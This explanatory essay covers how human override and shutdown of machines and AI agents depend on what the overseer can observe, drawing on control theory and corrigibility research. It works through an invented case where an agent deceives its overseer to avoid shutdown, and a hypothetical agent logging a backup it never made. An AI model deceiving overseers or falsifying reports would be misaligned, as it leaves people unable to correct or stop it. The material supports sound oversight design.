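# Keeping Human Override Effective When the Overseer Cannot See the System Clearly

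## What is a human override, and what can an overseer lose sight of?

A human override is an order from a person that takes precedence over what a machine or software would otherwise do. Examples include pressing the stop button on a factory robot, taking control of a pump from the local computer that normally runs it, and halting an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps) in the middle of a job. Shutdown is the bluntest kind of override, but an overseer may also take control for a while and then give it back.

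A human override needs a command that works and a person who knows when to give it. A person who cannot tell when a machine is misbehaving will stop it too late or not at all, or will keep stopping it when it is working well. This need for knowledge is easy to overlook because a stop button seems sufficient on its own. Control theory, the engineering of systems that are steered by feedback, has studied the effects of poor information for decades. AI safety research reached the same problem by asking whether a capable machine would let anyone stop it.

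### The loop

The parts of an override form a loop. The overseen system is the machine or AI agent, together with whatever it affects. Reports on this system travel over an observation link to the overseer, the person or team entitled to stop or correct it. The overseer decides what to do and sends the order back over a command link. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides every control loop in much the same way, into sensing, decision-making and intervention.

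The link that carries the sensor's reports and the link that carries commands can each fail while the other works. Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues model this in *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*. At every time step, one random draw decides whether the sensor's report gets through, and another decides whether the command does. The model therefore has to specify what the machine does when no command arrives, which the ordinary picture of a stop button leaves out. In the main version, the machine applies no input. It could instead repeat the last command it received, though a comparison in the same paper seemed to favour applying no input.

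This kind of rule is a fallback, which determines what the system does on its own when reports or commands stop arriving. Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for a conveyor belt but a poor one for a drone in the air.

An overseer does not have to act in every cycle of the loop. Schenato and colleagues describe the supervisory systems that utilities and railways use, in which local computers run the pumps and track switches and send readings to a control room. The operator there steps in only to overrule the computers. An engineer who watches an AI agent's log, ready to issue a stop command, is in a similar position.

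The overseer would like to know the system's state, meaning everything about it now that affects what it will do next. The textbook chapter *State Observers and State Feedback* (2017) defines state as a summary of everything in the past that is relevant to future behaviour. For a thrown ball, position and velocity are nearly enough, and the thrower's earlier movements no longer matter. An AI agent's state would include the files it has changed, the commands still running, the passwords it holds, any other agents it has started and the contents of its working memory.

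Nobody watches the system's full state directly, so the overseer has to infer it. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from the reports received over time. If a tracker reports only a car's position, the overseer can still calculate its speed from two positions a minute apart. But the overseer can't work out the car's position from speed reports alone without knowing where it started.

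### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it lets itself be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating the overseer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion because of a worry about machines that pursue goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running, so by default such an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. To study the problem in miniature, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set out five criteria for the goals its programmers should give it:

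1. The goals must favour shutting down once someone presses the button.
2. They must give the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. They must give it no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. They must favour building helper or successor agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent should pursue the task its programmers gave it.

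The 2015 paper offered no design that met all five. The criterion about causing a press conflicts with the one about preventing a press, as an invented example shows. Suppose that finishing the job undisturbed is worth 10 points to the agent, and that there is an even chance of someone pressing the button. The agent can use deception to cut that chance to 10 per cent, but finishing the job is then worth only 9 points. Let *c* be the score it earns for shutting down when told. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* if it leaves the overseer alone and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* if it deceives the overseer. Deception has the higher expected score whenever *c* is below 7.75.

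Now suppose the agent could give up the same point to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, say by misbehaving on purpose. It gains by doing so whenever *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of both results. They also showed that, in their simplest model, the programmers can remove both motives by setting *c* equal to the most the agent could earn by carrying on, which here is 10.

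The deceiving agent makes the overseer less likely to press the button by influencing what the overseer believes, without ever touching the button itself. Interfering with the observation link can therefore defeat an override as effectively as interfering with the command link.

The same paper also describes corrigibility more generally, in four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes and builds new agents. Of these four parts and the five criteria, only the part about breakages calls for the agent to volunteer information. The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further in a 2017 essay with the same title, *Corrigibility*, where he included helping people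 to "remain informed about the AI's behavior" as a feature of a corrigible system.

The criteria themselves are disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

### Three guarantees

A promise that people can always stop a system could mean that the system will obey a command to stop, that it has no motive to prevent people from giving that command, or that the override will make things better. A system can meet one of these guarantees without meeting the others. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives definitions that help distinguish them.

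The first is called obedience. A system is obedient if it and any agents it has started shut down with probability 1 whenever the overseer requests shutdown. The definition covers requests that would never come up in normal running, so it is stricter than a good record of past compliance.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent whose goals give it no motive to resist override. This is harder to test than compliance, because an agent that complied yesterday may have done so for reasons that will not hold tomorrow. Partly because of this, Carey and Everitt prefer definitions based on behaviour, which a tester can apply without access to the agent's internals.

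The guarantee of better outcomes depends on the human as well as the system. Carey and Everitt call a system beneficial if the expected result for the human is no worse than a neutral level, which they set at zero. They prove that a system is beneficial if it is obedient, the human is vigilant, and shutting down does no harm on average. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, given the information they have. Without the third condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

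A system can provide some of these guarantees without the others. A mains plug guarantees obedience but not benefit, because pulling it stops the machine whether or not stopping is beneficial. Utility indifference, a proposal in the research literature, gives the agent a compensating reward so that it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown button. According to Carey and Everitt, this removes the motive to interfere but gives the agent no reason to maintain a mechanism that it needs only for shutting down. In their running example, a chatbot has a user who may or may not want to keep talking. One possible policy is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user orders. This policy is disobedient, but in the example it reveals what the user really values, and the chatbot still shuts down when it should.

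Loss of sight may therefore affect each guarantee differently. Pulling a plug may work equally well whether or not the overseer can see what the system is doing. Researchers use formal models of the off-switch, which treat the human and the AI as players in a game, to study whether an AI that knows more than its overseer has a motive to resist. Carey and Everitt point out that a person with no information can still be vigilant by ordering shutdown every time. With better information, that person can stay vigilant while ordering fewer shutdowns.

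### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only what they call a "pseudo-option".
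- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and to pick an action that would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on that action and follow through. Drink and fatigue undermine this, and so does a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

This is a conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues say that other accounts are possible. The focus here is the second condition, epistemic access, and how it affects the first. If an overseer cannot tell when to press a stop button, the button comes close to being a pseudo-option even if it works perfectly. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reach a similar view from the management literature, where control involves both observation and the capacity to act directly.

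An overseer's knowledge may in turn depend on having a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The study measured how people felt, which is weaker evidence than a measure of what they knew.

An overseer who receives every report can still lack epistemic access because there isn't time to read them all. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 82 AI-graded student answers and 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

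### Five ways to lose sight

The five kinds of degraded sight below are slightly rearranged from Chin and colleagues' list of ways sensing can fail. The everyday examples are also theirs. The AI examples are invented, and all involve one agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database overnight while an engineer watches its log.

| Reports are... | Everyday case | The database agent |
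|---|---|---|
| Missing | Low sun blinds a truck driver, who briefly sees nothing of the road | The logging service crashes and the agent keeps working |
| Late | A political party relies on a poll from before a scandal | The log updates once an hour, and the agent issues thousands of commands in between |
| Too coarse | A driver without his glasses sees other vehicles but not a child running into the road | The log reads "60 per cent complete", whichever records the agent is changing |
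| Silent about part of the state | A bus company judges demand from its timetable app, which many elderly passengers never open | The log covers the database but leaves out the emails the agent sends |
| False | Ice blocks an airliner's speed sensors and the crew get unreliable readings | The agent writes "backup checked" when it has made no backup |

The airliner was Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control of it. Chin and colleagues cite the accident to show that a sensing failure can be catastrophic without affecting every sensor. It counts here as a case of false reports rather than missing ones because the speed sensors kept giving readings, though unreliable ones.

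That difference matters because an overseer can notice some of these problems but not others. An engineer who sees a blank screen knows that information is missing and can stop the agent as a precaution. A time stamp shows that a report is late. But a log that omits the emails looks just like the log of an agent that sent none, and a false entry looks like a true one, so the overseer has no sign that anything is wrong. Real cases can also combine these problems. The bus company's data are incomplete, and because they always leave out the same people, they also distort the picture of who rides the bus.

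### A model with one number

Much of the mathematics in this field starts from a system whose state is a single number, *x*, such as the distance by which a truck has drifted from the middle of its lane. At every step the system multiplies that number by a fixed factor *a*, the overseer adds a correction *u*, and the world adds some noise *w*:

next *x* = *a* × *x* + *u* + *w*

Sahai and Mitter use this model in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, with noise that stays within a known bound and a noisy channel between the part that observes *x* and the part that corrects it. Without correction, errors shrink if *a* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With *a* = 1.5, an error of 1 grows to 7.6 after five steps and about 58 after ten.

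An overseer who sees *x* exactly can choose *u* to cancel *a* × *x*, leaving only the new noise. With only an estimate of *x*, the overseer cancels *a* times the estimate, which leaves the noise plus *a* times the estimation error, so the system amplifies every error in the estimate.

Suppose the noise can push *x* by up to 0.5 either way each step, *a* is 1.5, and the overseer knows *x* exactly when the reports stop. After one step the estimate may be wrong by 0.5, then by 1.25, then by about 2.4, and after ten steps by almost 57. The command link may still work perfectly, but the overseer no longer knows which way to push. If *a* were 0.5, losing the reports would be harmless, since the estimate could never be wrong by more than 1 and doing nothing would be a sound fallback.

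The model also covers all but one of the other kinds of degraded sight. A report that arrives three steps late leaves the overseer as uncertain as a fresh report followed by three steps without a report. A coarse report, rounded to the nearest whole number, can be wrong by 0.5 on arrival. A false report leads the overseer to make a correction that pushes the system off course. The exception is a report that leaves out part of the system's state, which needs a model with at least two numbers because this one has only one.

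An AI agent's state is not one number either, and its mistakes need not compound at a fixed rate. An agent that builds each piece of work on an earlier wrong assumption resembles a system with *a* above 1, but we can apply a theorem about the model to the agent only after showing that the agent satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

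## What must the overseer be able to tell apart?

In the one-number model, the overseer needs a close estimate of the state because the size of the right correction depends on it. An overseer with a stop button needs less information because there are only two choices. Reports are good enough if they separate the situations that call for stopping from those that don't. The engineer watching the database agent has to know whether it is about to delete something that has no backup, but not which of a million records it is copying.

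### What a report is worth

In a made-up example, an AI agent proposes one job after another, and the overseer can let each job run or stop it. Nine in ten jobs are harmless and gain 1 point, while one in ten does damage and loses 20. A stopped job scores 0. Letting every job run scores an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so without further information it is better to stop every job.

Suppose the overseer now gets a report on each job, green for harmless or red for harmful, which is correct with probability *q* for both kinds of job. An overseer who runs the green jobs and stops the red ones gains 1 point when a job is harmless and the report is right, which has probability 0.9*q*. The overseer loses 20 when a job is harmful and the report is wrong, which has probability 0.1(1 − *q*). The average score is therefore

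0.9*q* − 20 × 0.1(1 − *q*) = 2.9*q* − 2

This is above zero only if *q* is above about 0.69. Between about 0.31 and 0.69, the report is worthless. Below about 0.31, it is wrong often enough that the overseer can gain by doing the opposite.

The value of an override is the expected payoff when the overseer makes the best use of the stop option and the reports, minus the payoff of the better fixed decision, either always stopping or never stopping. Here that fixed decision has a payoff of 0.

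| *q* | Score from following the report | Chance that a green job is harmless | Value of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.26 | 93.1% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 97.3% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 98.8% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 |

A report that is right 60 per cent of the time carries some information, but in the first row it is not enough to change the overseer's decision. Running a job is worthwhile only if the chance that it is harmless is above 20 in 21, or 95.2 per cent. A green report at *q* = 0.6 raises that chance from 90 to only 93.1 per cent, so the overseer should stop the job whatever colour the report is. In the last row the overseer already makes the right choice every time, so more detail about the job would not help.

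The comparison with a fixed decision matters because a stop button can also do harm. If a bad job lost 5 points instead of 20, letting every job run would score 0.4, while following a report with *q* = 0.6 would score 0.34. An overseer who stopped every job reported red would then do worse than one with no stop button.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose the loss is again 20 and there are two detectors. The first turns red for every harmful job but also for 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so it is right 73 per cent of the time. The second never turns red for a harmless job but misses 30 per cent of the harmful ones, so it is right 97 per cent of the time. The override is worth 0.63 with the first detector and only 0.30 with the second, because stopping a harmless job loses much less than allowing a harmful one. All these calculations assume that the overseer knows the odds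 and the error rates, which is a lot to assume about a new AI agent.

### Controllable and observable specifications

Supervisory control theory addresses the same question without probabilities. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, trace it to work by Ramadge and Wonham in the early 1980s. The theory applies to discrete event systems, which jump from one state to another when something happens, such as a machine starting, a part arriving or someone deleting a file. Ramadge and Wonham modelled these systems as finite automata, finite lists of states with labelled arrows between them.

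A history is the sequence of events so far, and a specification is the set of histories that the designer permits. The supervisor is a rule that determines, after each event it observes, which events may come next. It works by forbidding events, and Wonham and colleagues explain that it was named "supervisor" to distinguish it from a controller, which forces events to happen. In these terms, a stop command forbids every event that the supervisor can forbid.

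An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it. A specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system from a permitted history to a forbidden one. For example, if the supervisor cannot stop a full tank from overflowing, a rule that permits full tanks but forbids overflows is not controllable.

An event is observable if the supervisor sees it happen, and some events are not observable. Two histories are lookalikes if they differ only in events that the supervisor does not see (the term comes from Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*). A specification is observable if permitted lookalikes never require opposite decisions about the same event. If the specification permits an event *σ* after a history *s*, and *σ* could also happen after a permitted lookalike *s*′, then the specification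 must permit *σ* after *s*′ too. Otherwise, as Schmidt explains in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, the supervisor would have to enable and disable *σ* on the same evidence.

Lin and Wonham showed in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) that a supervisor can allow all the permitted histories and no others if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. Systems with tasks to complete must also meet a technical condition about which histories count as finished. If the specification fails either condition, a stricter supervisor may still keep the system safe, but it will have to forbid some histories the designer wanted to permit.

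A specification is observable if the overseer can tell apart the histories that need different decisions. The overseer does not have to be able to work out the system's state, as they would for the system itself to be observable.

### Losing one event

In a small invented automaton, the database agent copies the records, then either makes a backup or skips it, and may then delete the old database. The overseer can block the deletion but none of the earlier steps. The specification allows deletion only after a backup. This specification is controllable because the overseer can block the only step it forbids. It is observable only if the reports let the overseer tell whether the agent made the backup.

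| Event the overseer sees | Reports before a safe deletion | Reports before an unsafe deletion | Can the overseer enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | "Backup" | None | Yes |
| None of them | None | None | No |
| Copying | "Copied" | "Copied" | No |
| Skipping | None | "Skipped" | Yes |

An overseer who sees only the backup can enforce the rule by blocking deletion until the backup is reported. Without that report, no overseer can enforce it, because the history with the backup looks the same as the history without it, and deletion should be allowed only in the first. Reporting the copying instead doesn't help, since it happens in both histories. Reporting that the backup was skipped does make the rule enforceable again. An overseer with none of these reports could still forbid all deletions, which is safe but prevents the agent from ever finishing the job.

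Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* gives an example closer to a real installation. Two cars in a warehouse travel along the same four tracks and must never be on track 1, 2 or 3 together. Sensors show when a car enters track 1 and when it enters track 4. This is enough information for a supervisor to control the cars with a single traffic light, which lets one car onto track 1 and holds the other until the first reaches track 4. The method works even though the supervisor can't tell which of the first three tracks the car is on.

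The missing detail makes the warehouse slower. With a sensor on every track, the second car could set off once the first had reached track 3, and wait on track 2 for track 3 to clear. Su then moves the sensor at the entrance to track 4 back to the entrance to track 3. The number of sensors stays the same, but the synthesis program now returns an empty result. Su leaves the reason as homework. The reason is probably that the sensors now report when a car enters track 3 but not when it leaves, so it is never safe to let the second car through.

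When a specification is not observable, the designer has to allow less than it permits, and there may be no single best way to do so. Suppose the overseer of the database agent sees neither the backup nor the skip, but can block both skipping and deletion. Blocking an event does not require seeing it. One supervisor lets the agent skip backups and forbids all deletions, while another forbids skipping and allows deletions. Each works without any reports, but neither allows everything the other does, and a supervisor that allowed both sets of histories would fail.

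If a specification is uncontrollable, there is always one least restrictive version of it that a supervisor can enforce, so controllability alone does not cause this difficulty. Cai and colleagues get a similar guarantee when the supervisor sees only part of the system. They use a stricter test, relative observability, which compares histories that look the same to the supervisor across a larger, fixed set. There is always a least restrictive version that passes this test, though it may be more restrictive than necessary.

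### Lost and late reports

The discussion so far assumes that the supervisor sees every observable event. Alves (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Networked Discrete Event Systems with Timing Structure*, describes a way to drop that assumption. Each event whose report may be lost gets a copy that changes the system in the same way but produces no report. A history with two such events becomes four histories, one for each combination of received and lost reports, and the designer looks for lookalikes among all of them.

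Alves and colleagues had earlier defined two standards for a supervisor facing such losses. Under strong robust observability, the supervisor can still allow everything in the specification. Under weak robust observability, it allows everything in the specification when all the reports arrive, but restricts the system to a smaller set of permitted histories when some are missing.

The two working designs for the database agent differ by this measure. In the design that uses backup reports, a missing report leads the overseer to block a safe deletion. The job stalls, but no data is lost, so the design meets the weak standard. In the design that uses skip reports, the overseer takes a missing report to mean that a backup was made and allows the agent to delete the only copy, so the design meets neither standard. A rule that grants permission when a report arrives is therefore safer than one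 that grants it when none does, even though both pass the original test.

Sensors can also fail permanently. *Bounded Sensor Failure Tolerant Supervisory Control* (Rohloff, 2012) considers sensors that break without any sign and send nothing afterwards. It defines the smallest and largest sets of behaviour the system could then show. With a broken skip sensor, the largest set would include deletion after every skipped backup.

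Delays tighten both of the theorem's conditions. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which reports may arrive up to *N* events late and commands up to *M* events late, and either may get lost within limits. For each event that the specification permits, at least one sequence of reports that could have arrived by then must rule out every permitted history after which the event would be forbidden. A backup report passes this test, but the absence of a skip report does not, because the skip report may still be on its way.

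The condition on commands is strict because the system keeps following the last command it received. If the specification permitted an event at any time during the last *M* events, and that event could still happen, the specification must still permit it now. Suppose the agent may delete the old database after a backup, but not once an auditor has opened it. The command to block deletion goes out when the auditor opens the database, and the agent could delete it before the command arrives. The specification fails even though the supervisor can prevent deletion, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the supervisor can prevent every event. The designer would have to change the procedure, for example by making the auditor wait until the agent confirms that deletion is off.

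A supervisor in this framework bases its decisions on a list of all the states the system might be in. Alves notes that the work leaves open whether another kind of supervisor might succeed where this kind fails. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2022) show in *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems* that the list should take account of commands as well as reports, since earlier commands may already have made some states unreachable. But the supervisor can't be sure which command the system is following. If reports can be up to two events late and commands up to three, the system could be following any command from the last five steps.

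Repetition is a simple remedy for lost commands if the number of losses has a firm limit. According to *Networked Supervisor Synthesis Against Lossy Channels with Bounded Network Delays* (2021), when at most *m* commands can be lost, sending the same command *m* + 1 times makes the link effectively lossless. A link that loses messages at random has no such limit, so repetition can't guarantee that a command arrives.

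Reports that travel by several routes may also arrive in the wrong order, which is the case that Alves's own model covers. When an agent changes a record and makes a backup, the backup contains the change only if the agent changed the record first. If the reports of these two actions can arrive in either order and have no reliable time stamps, the overseer can't tell which action came first.

Oversight can also be split between two supervisors who send each other reports. As Alves recounts, Tripakis showed that if those reports can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable pair of supervisors exists.

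### The fewest sensors

If an override needs only certain distinctions, a designer can ask which sensors are worth having. In the automaton above, a sensor for either the backup or the skip is enough. Larger systems have far more possible combinations of sensors. Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz studied how to find the cheapest set that still allows a supervisor to do its work in *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control*. They concluded that even a good approximation most likely can't be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

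Sensors do not have to stay on all the time. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) gives the example of a fault that the observer can rule out if event *b* does not follow event *a*. The sensor for *b* can stay off until *a* has happened. For the database agent, the engineer could likewise ignore the backup log until the agent is close to deleting something.

Wang, Lafortune and Lin, in *Optimal Sensor Activation in Controlled Discrete Event Systems*, call a policy for switching sensors on and off minimal if any less sensing would prevent the supervisor from carrying out its control law correctly. A minimal policy therefore has no spare sensing to make up for a missing report.

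Hou, Weng and Li (2023), in *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems*, give an example in which delay alone makes a policy fail. A hidden fault occurs between event *b* and event *a*. Under the policy, the supervisor watches for *b*, then switches on the sensor for *a*, and takes the sequence *b*, *a* as proof of the fault. This works if reports and commands are instantaneous. If reports can take one unit of time and commands two, the order to switch on the second sensor may arrive after *a* has begun. The supervisor then sees only *b*, just as it would if no fault had occurred. Hou and colleagues provide algorithms for finding minimal policies that work for any delays within known bounds.

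### Applying the theorem to AI agents

The theorem requires a complete list of the events that can happen and a written specification of which sequences are acceptable. In the standard theory, both the system and the specification are finite automata. An agent that can write and run code does not come with such a list. It could delete a database by thousands of commands, including one inside a script it wrote a minute earlier. If the designer's model has a single event called "delete" and the supervisor watches for only one of those commands, the theorem guarantees nothing about the rest.

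The specification can be as hard to supply as the list. "Delete only after a backup" is easy to write as a set of permitted histories, but "Do not mislead the customer" is hard to write that way because whether a message misleads depends on what it means and what the customer already believes.

The fit is better when an agent can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools, and a gateway records each call and can refuse it. The designer then knows which calls are possible and can write rules about their order. The records must still contain whatever the rules depend on. For example, a gateway that records only "email sent" can't support a rule about what the emails contain.

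The number of states is another obstacle. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each form a system of about 10 million states. Checking whether a specification is observable takes polynomial time in the number of states, but building the supervisor cannot be done in polynomial time if, as is usually assumed, P is not equal to NP. They also wrote in 2018 that methods for handling partial observation did not yet have a large catalogue of realistic applications. The theory has therefore been tested little on ordinary machinery, let alone on AI agents.

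The theorem's proof that a supervisor exists depends on the finite model, but its proof that none can exist when observability fails is much simpler and still holds despite these objections. If an overseer receives the same reports after two histories, a fixed rule gives the same decision after both. That decision must be wrong in one case if the overseer should stop the system after one history and let it continue after the other. This is true whether the overseer is a person or software, and it doesn't require a complete list of events. Deciding by coin toss doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of stopping is the same after both histories.

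For AI agents, then, the theorem is more useful for finding faults in an override than for certifying that it works. One pair of lookalikes shows that an override can't enforce its rule, and testers can search for such pairs without a model of the whole agent. They could run the database job once with a backup and once without, then compare the two logs up to the deletion. If the logs match, an engineer who sees only the logs has no basis for stopping one run and allowing the other.

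## How many reports and commands can go missing before control is lost?

Reports that separate the right situations are useless if they don't arrive. Wireless links drop messages and logging services crash, and commands can also be lost on their way to the machine. For systems like the one-number model, engineers can calculate how much loss is possible before an override stops working. The answer depends on how fast errors grow, how long the outages last, and whether the overseer learns which commands took effect.

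### Estimating the state between reports

The Kalman filter, which dates from the 1960s, is the standard way to estimate a changing state from imperfect reports. It repeatedly predicts the next state from the current estimate and the latest command, compares that prediction with the next report, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the report.

Suppose the estimate of *x* is 10, *a* is 1.2 and the overseer sends a correction of −8. The filter predicts 1.2 × 10 − 8 = 4. If the report then reads 7, the new estimate falls between 4 and 7. It is closer to 7 when the prediction is more uncertain, and closer to 4 when the report is noisier.

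When a report is missing, the filter predicts and skips the other two steps. With *a* = 1.2, ten misses in a row make the existing error 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as large, and new noise adds to it. If the noise in the system and the noise in the reports both have an average square of 1, the typical error is about 0.8 when every report arrives and about 10.5 after ten misses. (Typical error here means the square root of the expected squared error.)

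A single report then removes almost all of the error that built up. The filter normally moves its estimate 66 per cent of the way towards each report, but after ten missed reports it moves 99 per cent of the way, and the typical error drops back to about 1. The system itself may take longer to recover, because the overseer was steering by a poor estimate for ten steps.

### The critical arrival probability

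Let *r* be the probability that a report arrives, and suppose that losses are independent, so one loss doesn't make the next more likely. Sinopoli, Schenato and four co-authors proved in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2004) that the expected squared error for an unstable system grows without limit if *r* is below a critical value. In the one-number model with *a* above 1, this critical value is 1 − 1/*a*².

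Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short derivation. The chance that exactly *j* steps have passed since the last report is *r*(1 − *r*)^*j*. Over those steps the squared error has grown by a factor of about *a*^(2*j*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible *j* gives an expected squared error roughly proportional to

*r* × [1 + *a*²(1 − *r*) + (*a*²(1 − *r*))² + (*a*²(1 − *r*))³ + …]

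This sum is finite only if *a*²(1 − *r*) is below 1, or equivalently if *r* is above 1 − 1/*a*². For *a* = 1.2, the critical value of *r* is about 0.31, so the overseer can lose more than two-thirds of the reports. For *a* = 2, where errors double at every step, the critical value is 0.75.

To show where the problem comes from, the table lists the terms of the sum for *a* = 2 at two arrival probabilities, one just below the critical value and one just above it.

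| Steps since the last report | Growth of the squared error | Contribution to the average, *r* = 0.7 | Contribution to the average, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 27 | 0.01 |

With *r* = 0.7, the overseer goes ten steps or more without a report only about six times in a million. But as blackouts get longer, the squared error grows faster than their probability falls, so the longest ones dominate the average.

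### The choice of average

The critical value depends on how the error is averaged, so Censi objects to treating it as the point at which an estimator stops working, as engineers often do. The average absolute error stays finite as long as *r* is above 1 − 1/*a*, which is about 0.17 for *a* = 1.2 and 0.5 for *a* = 2. With *a* = 2 and *r* = 0.6, the average absolute error is therefore finite while the average squared error is not. For the average fourth power of the error, the same derivation gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*a*⁴, or about 0.52 for *a* = 1.2 and 0.94 for *a* = 2.

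Censi also proves that, under standard conditions, the filter's uncertainty settles into a stable long-run distribution for any *r* above zero. One way of averaging, based on how easily an observer could tell two probability distributions apart, has no critical value. Censi concludes that the system's behaviour doesn't change in kind at the threshold, and that researchers would do better to study the whole distribution of errors.

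A calculation with the one-number model supports this. When *a* = 1.2 and the limit on the error is large, doubling the limit makes a breach about 3.5 times rarer at *r* = 0.28, 4 times rarer at the critical value of 0.31, and 4.6 times rarer at *r* = 0.33, with no jump as *r* crosses the critical value.

The critical value still matters to an overseer if harm grows with the square of the error, as collision damage grows with the square of speed. If harm grows faster, the overseer needs an arrival probability higher than 1 − 1/*a*².

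### Rare long blackouts

Being above any of these thresholds is little reassurance to someone worried about rare long blackouts. Suppose *a* is 1.2, a report is due every second, and the overseer can always recover control unless ten reports in a row go missing. With *r* = 0.5, well above the critical value, a blackout of at least that length begins about 42 times a day. To cut this to once a year, *r* has to be about 0.82. The useful calculation is how often a blackout will outlast the longest one the system can tolerate.

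That calculation relies on losses being independent, but real losses often come in bursts. Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, describe a link that switches between working and failed states with fixed chances at each step. For a broad class of systems that includes the one-number model, the expected squared error stays bounded if the chance of recovery at each step is above 1 − 1/*a*², and can grow without limit if it is below that. The chance that a working link fails doesn't affect this condition, provided it is above zero.

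A link that loses very few reports can therefore be worse than one that loses many. Suppose a link fails on average once in 1,000 working steps and then has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step. It delivers 99.6 per cent of its reports. With *a* = 1.2, however, 0.25 is below the critical value of 0.31, so the expected squared error grows without limit. A link that drops 65 per cent of reports independently keeps that error bounded. An engineer who records only the percentage of log entries that arrive would rank the two links in the wrong order.

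Both models also assume that losses are independent of what the system is doing. That is reasonable for radio interference, but not for an AI agent that runs on the same machine as its logging service. If a runaway job uses up the memory and crashes the logger, the reports stop when the overseer most needs them. No critical arrival probability applies to such an agent until someone has modelled how its behaviour affects losses.

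### Systems with several growing parts

A state made up of several numbers can have several growth factors, called eigenvalues. Without correction, a drone's tilt might grow by a factor of 1.5 per step and its sideways drift by 1.2. Schenato and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound on the critical arrival probability in such cases. The lower bound uses only the largest growth factor, which gives 1 − 1/1.5² = 0.56 for the drone. The upper bound uses the product of all the factors above 1, which gives 1 − 1/(1.5 × 1.2)² = 0.69.

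The lower bound is usually the true threshold. Mo and Sinopoli proved this in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) for a large class of systems, including those whose growth factors all differ in size, under mild technical conditions. The drone therefore needs 56 per cent of its reports.

Their counterexample has two quantities that double in size at every step, one of which also changes sign each time. A single sensor reports only their sum. Reports from even-numbered steps all contain the same combination of the two quantities, apart from scale and noise, so the overseer cannot separate the two from those reports alone, however many arrive. The overseer needs at least one report from an even step and one from an odd step. Losing every odd-step report is therefore enough to lose track, and the chance of that over *j* steps is about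 (1 − *r*)^(*j*/2). The squared error grows as 4^*j*, so it stays bounded only if 4√(1 − *r*) is below 1. This makes the critical value of *r* 15/16, or about 0.94, instead of 0.75.

Park and Sahai (2013), in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, traced all such exceptions to what they call eigenvalue cycles, in which parts of the state fall into a repeating pattern relative to the times of the reports. Similarly, a wheel that turns exactly once between camera frames seems to stand still. If the underlying physical system runs in continuous time, taking readings at slightly random times instead of at fixed intervals brings the critical value back to the lower bound with probability 1.

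Another remedy is to put more into each report. As Hespanha and Mesquita explain, a sensor with its own processor can run the Kalman filter and send its current estimate instead of its latest reading. The critical value is then always the lower bound, because each message contains all the useful information from earlier ones. Including the last several readings in every message should work nearly as well and requires less computation at the sensor.

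The database agent's log could follow the same principle, though only by analogy. Each entry could list every table copied so far, every process still running and the time of the last backup, which would make up for any missing earlier entries. An entry that reads only "table 7 copied" relies on the reader having seen the earlier ones.

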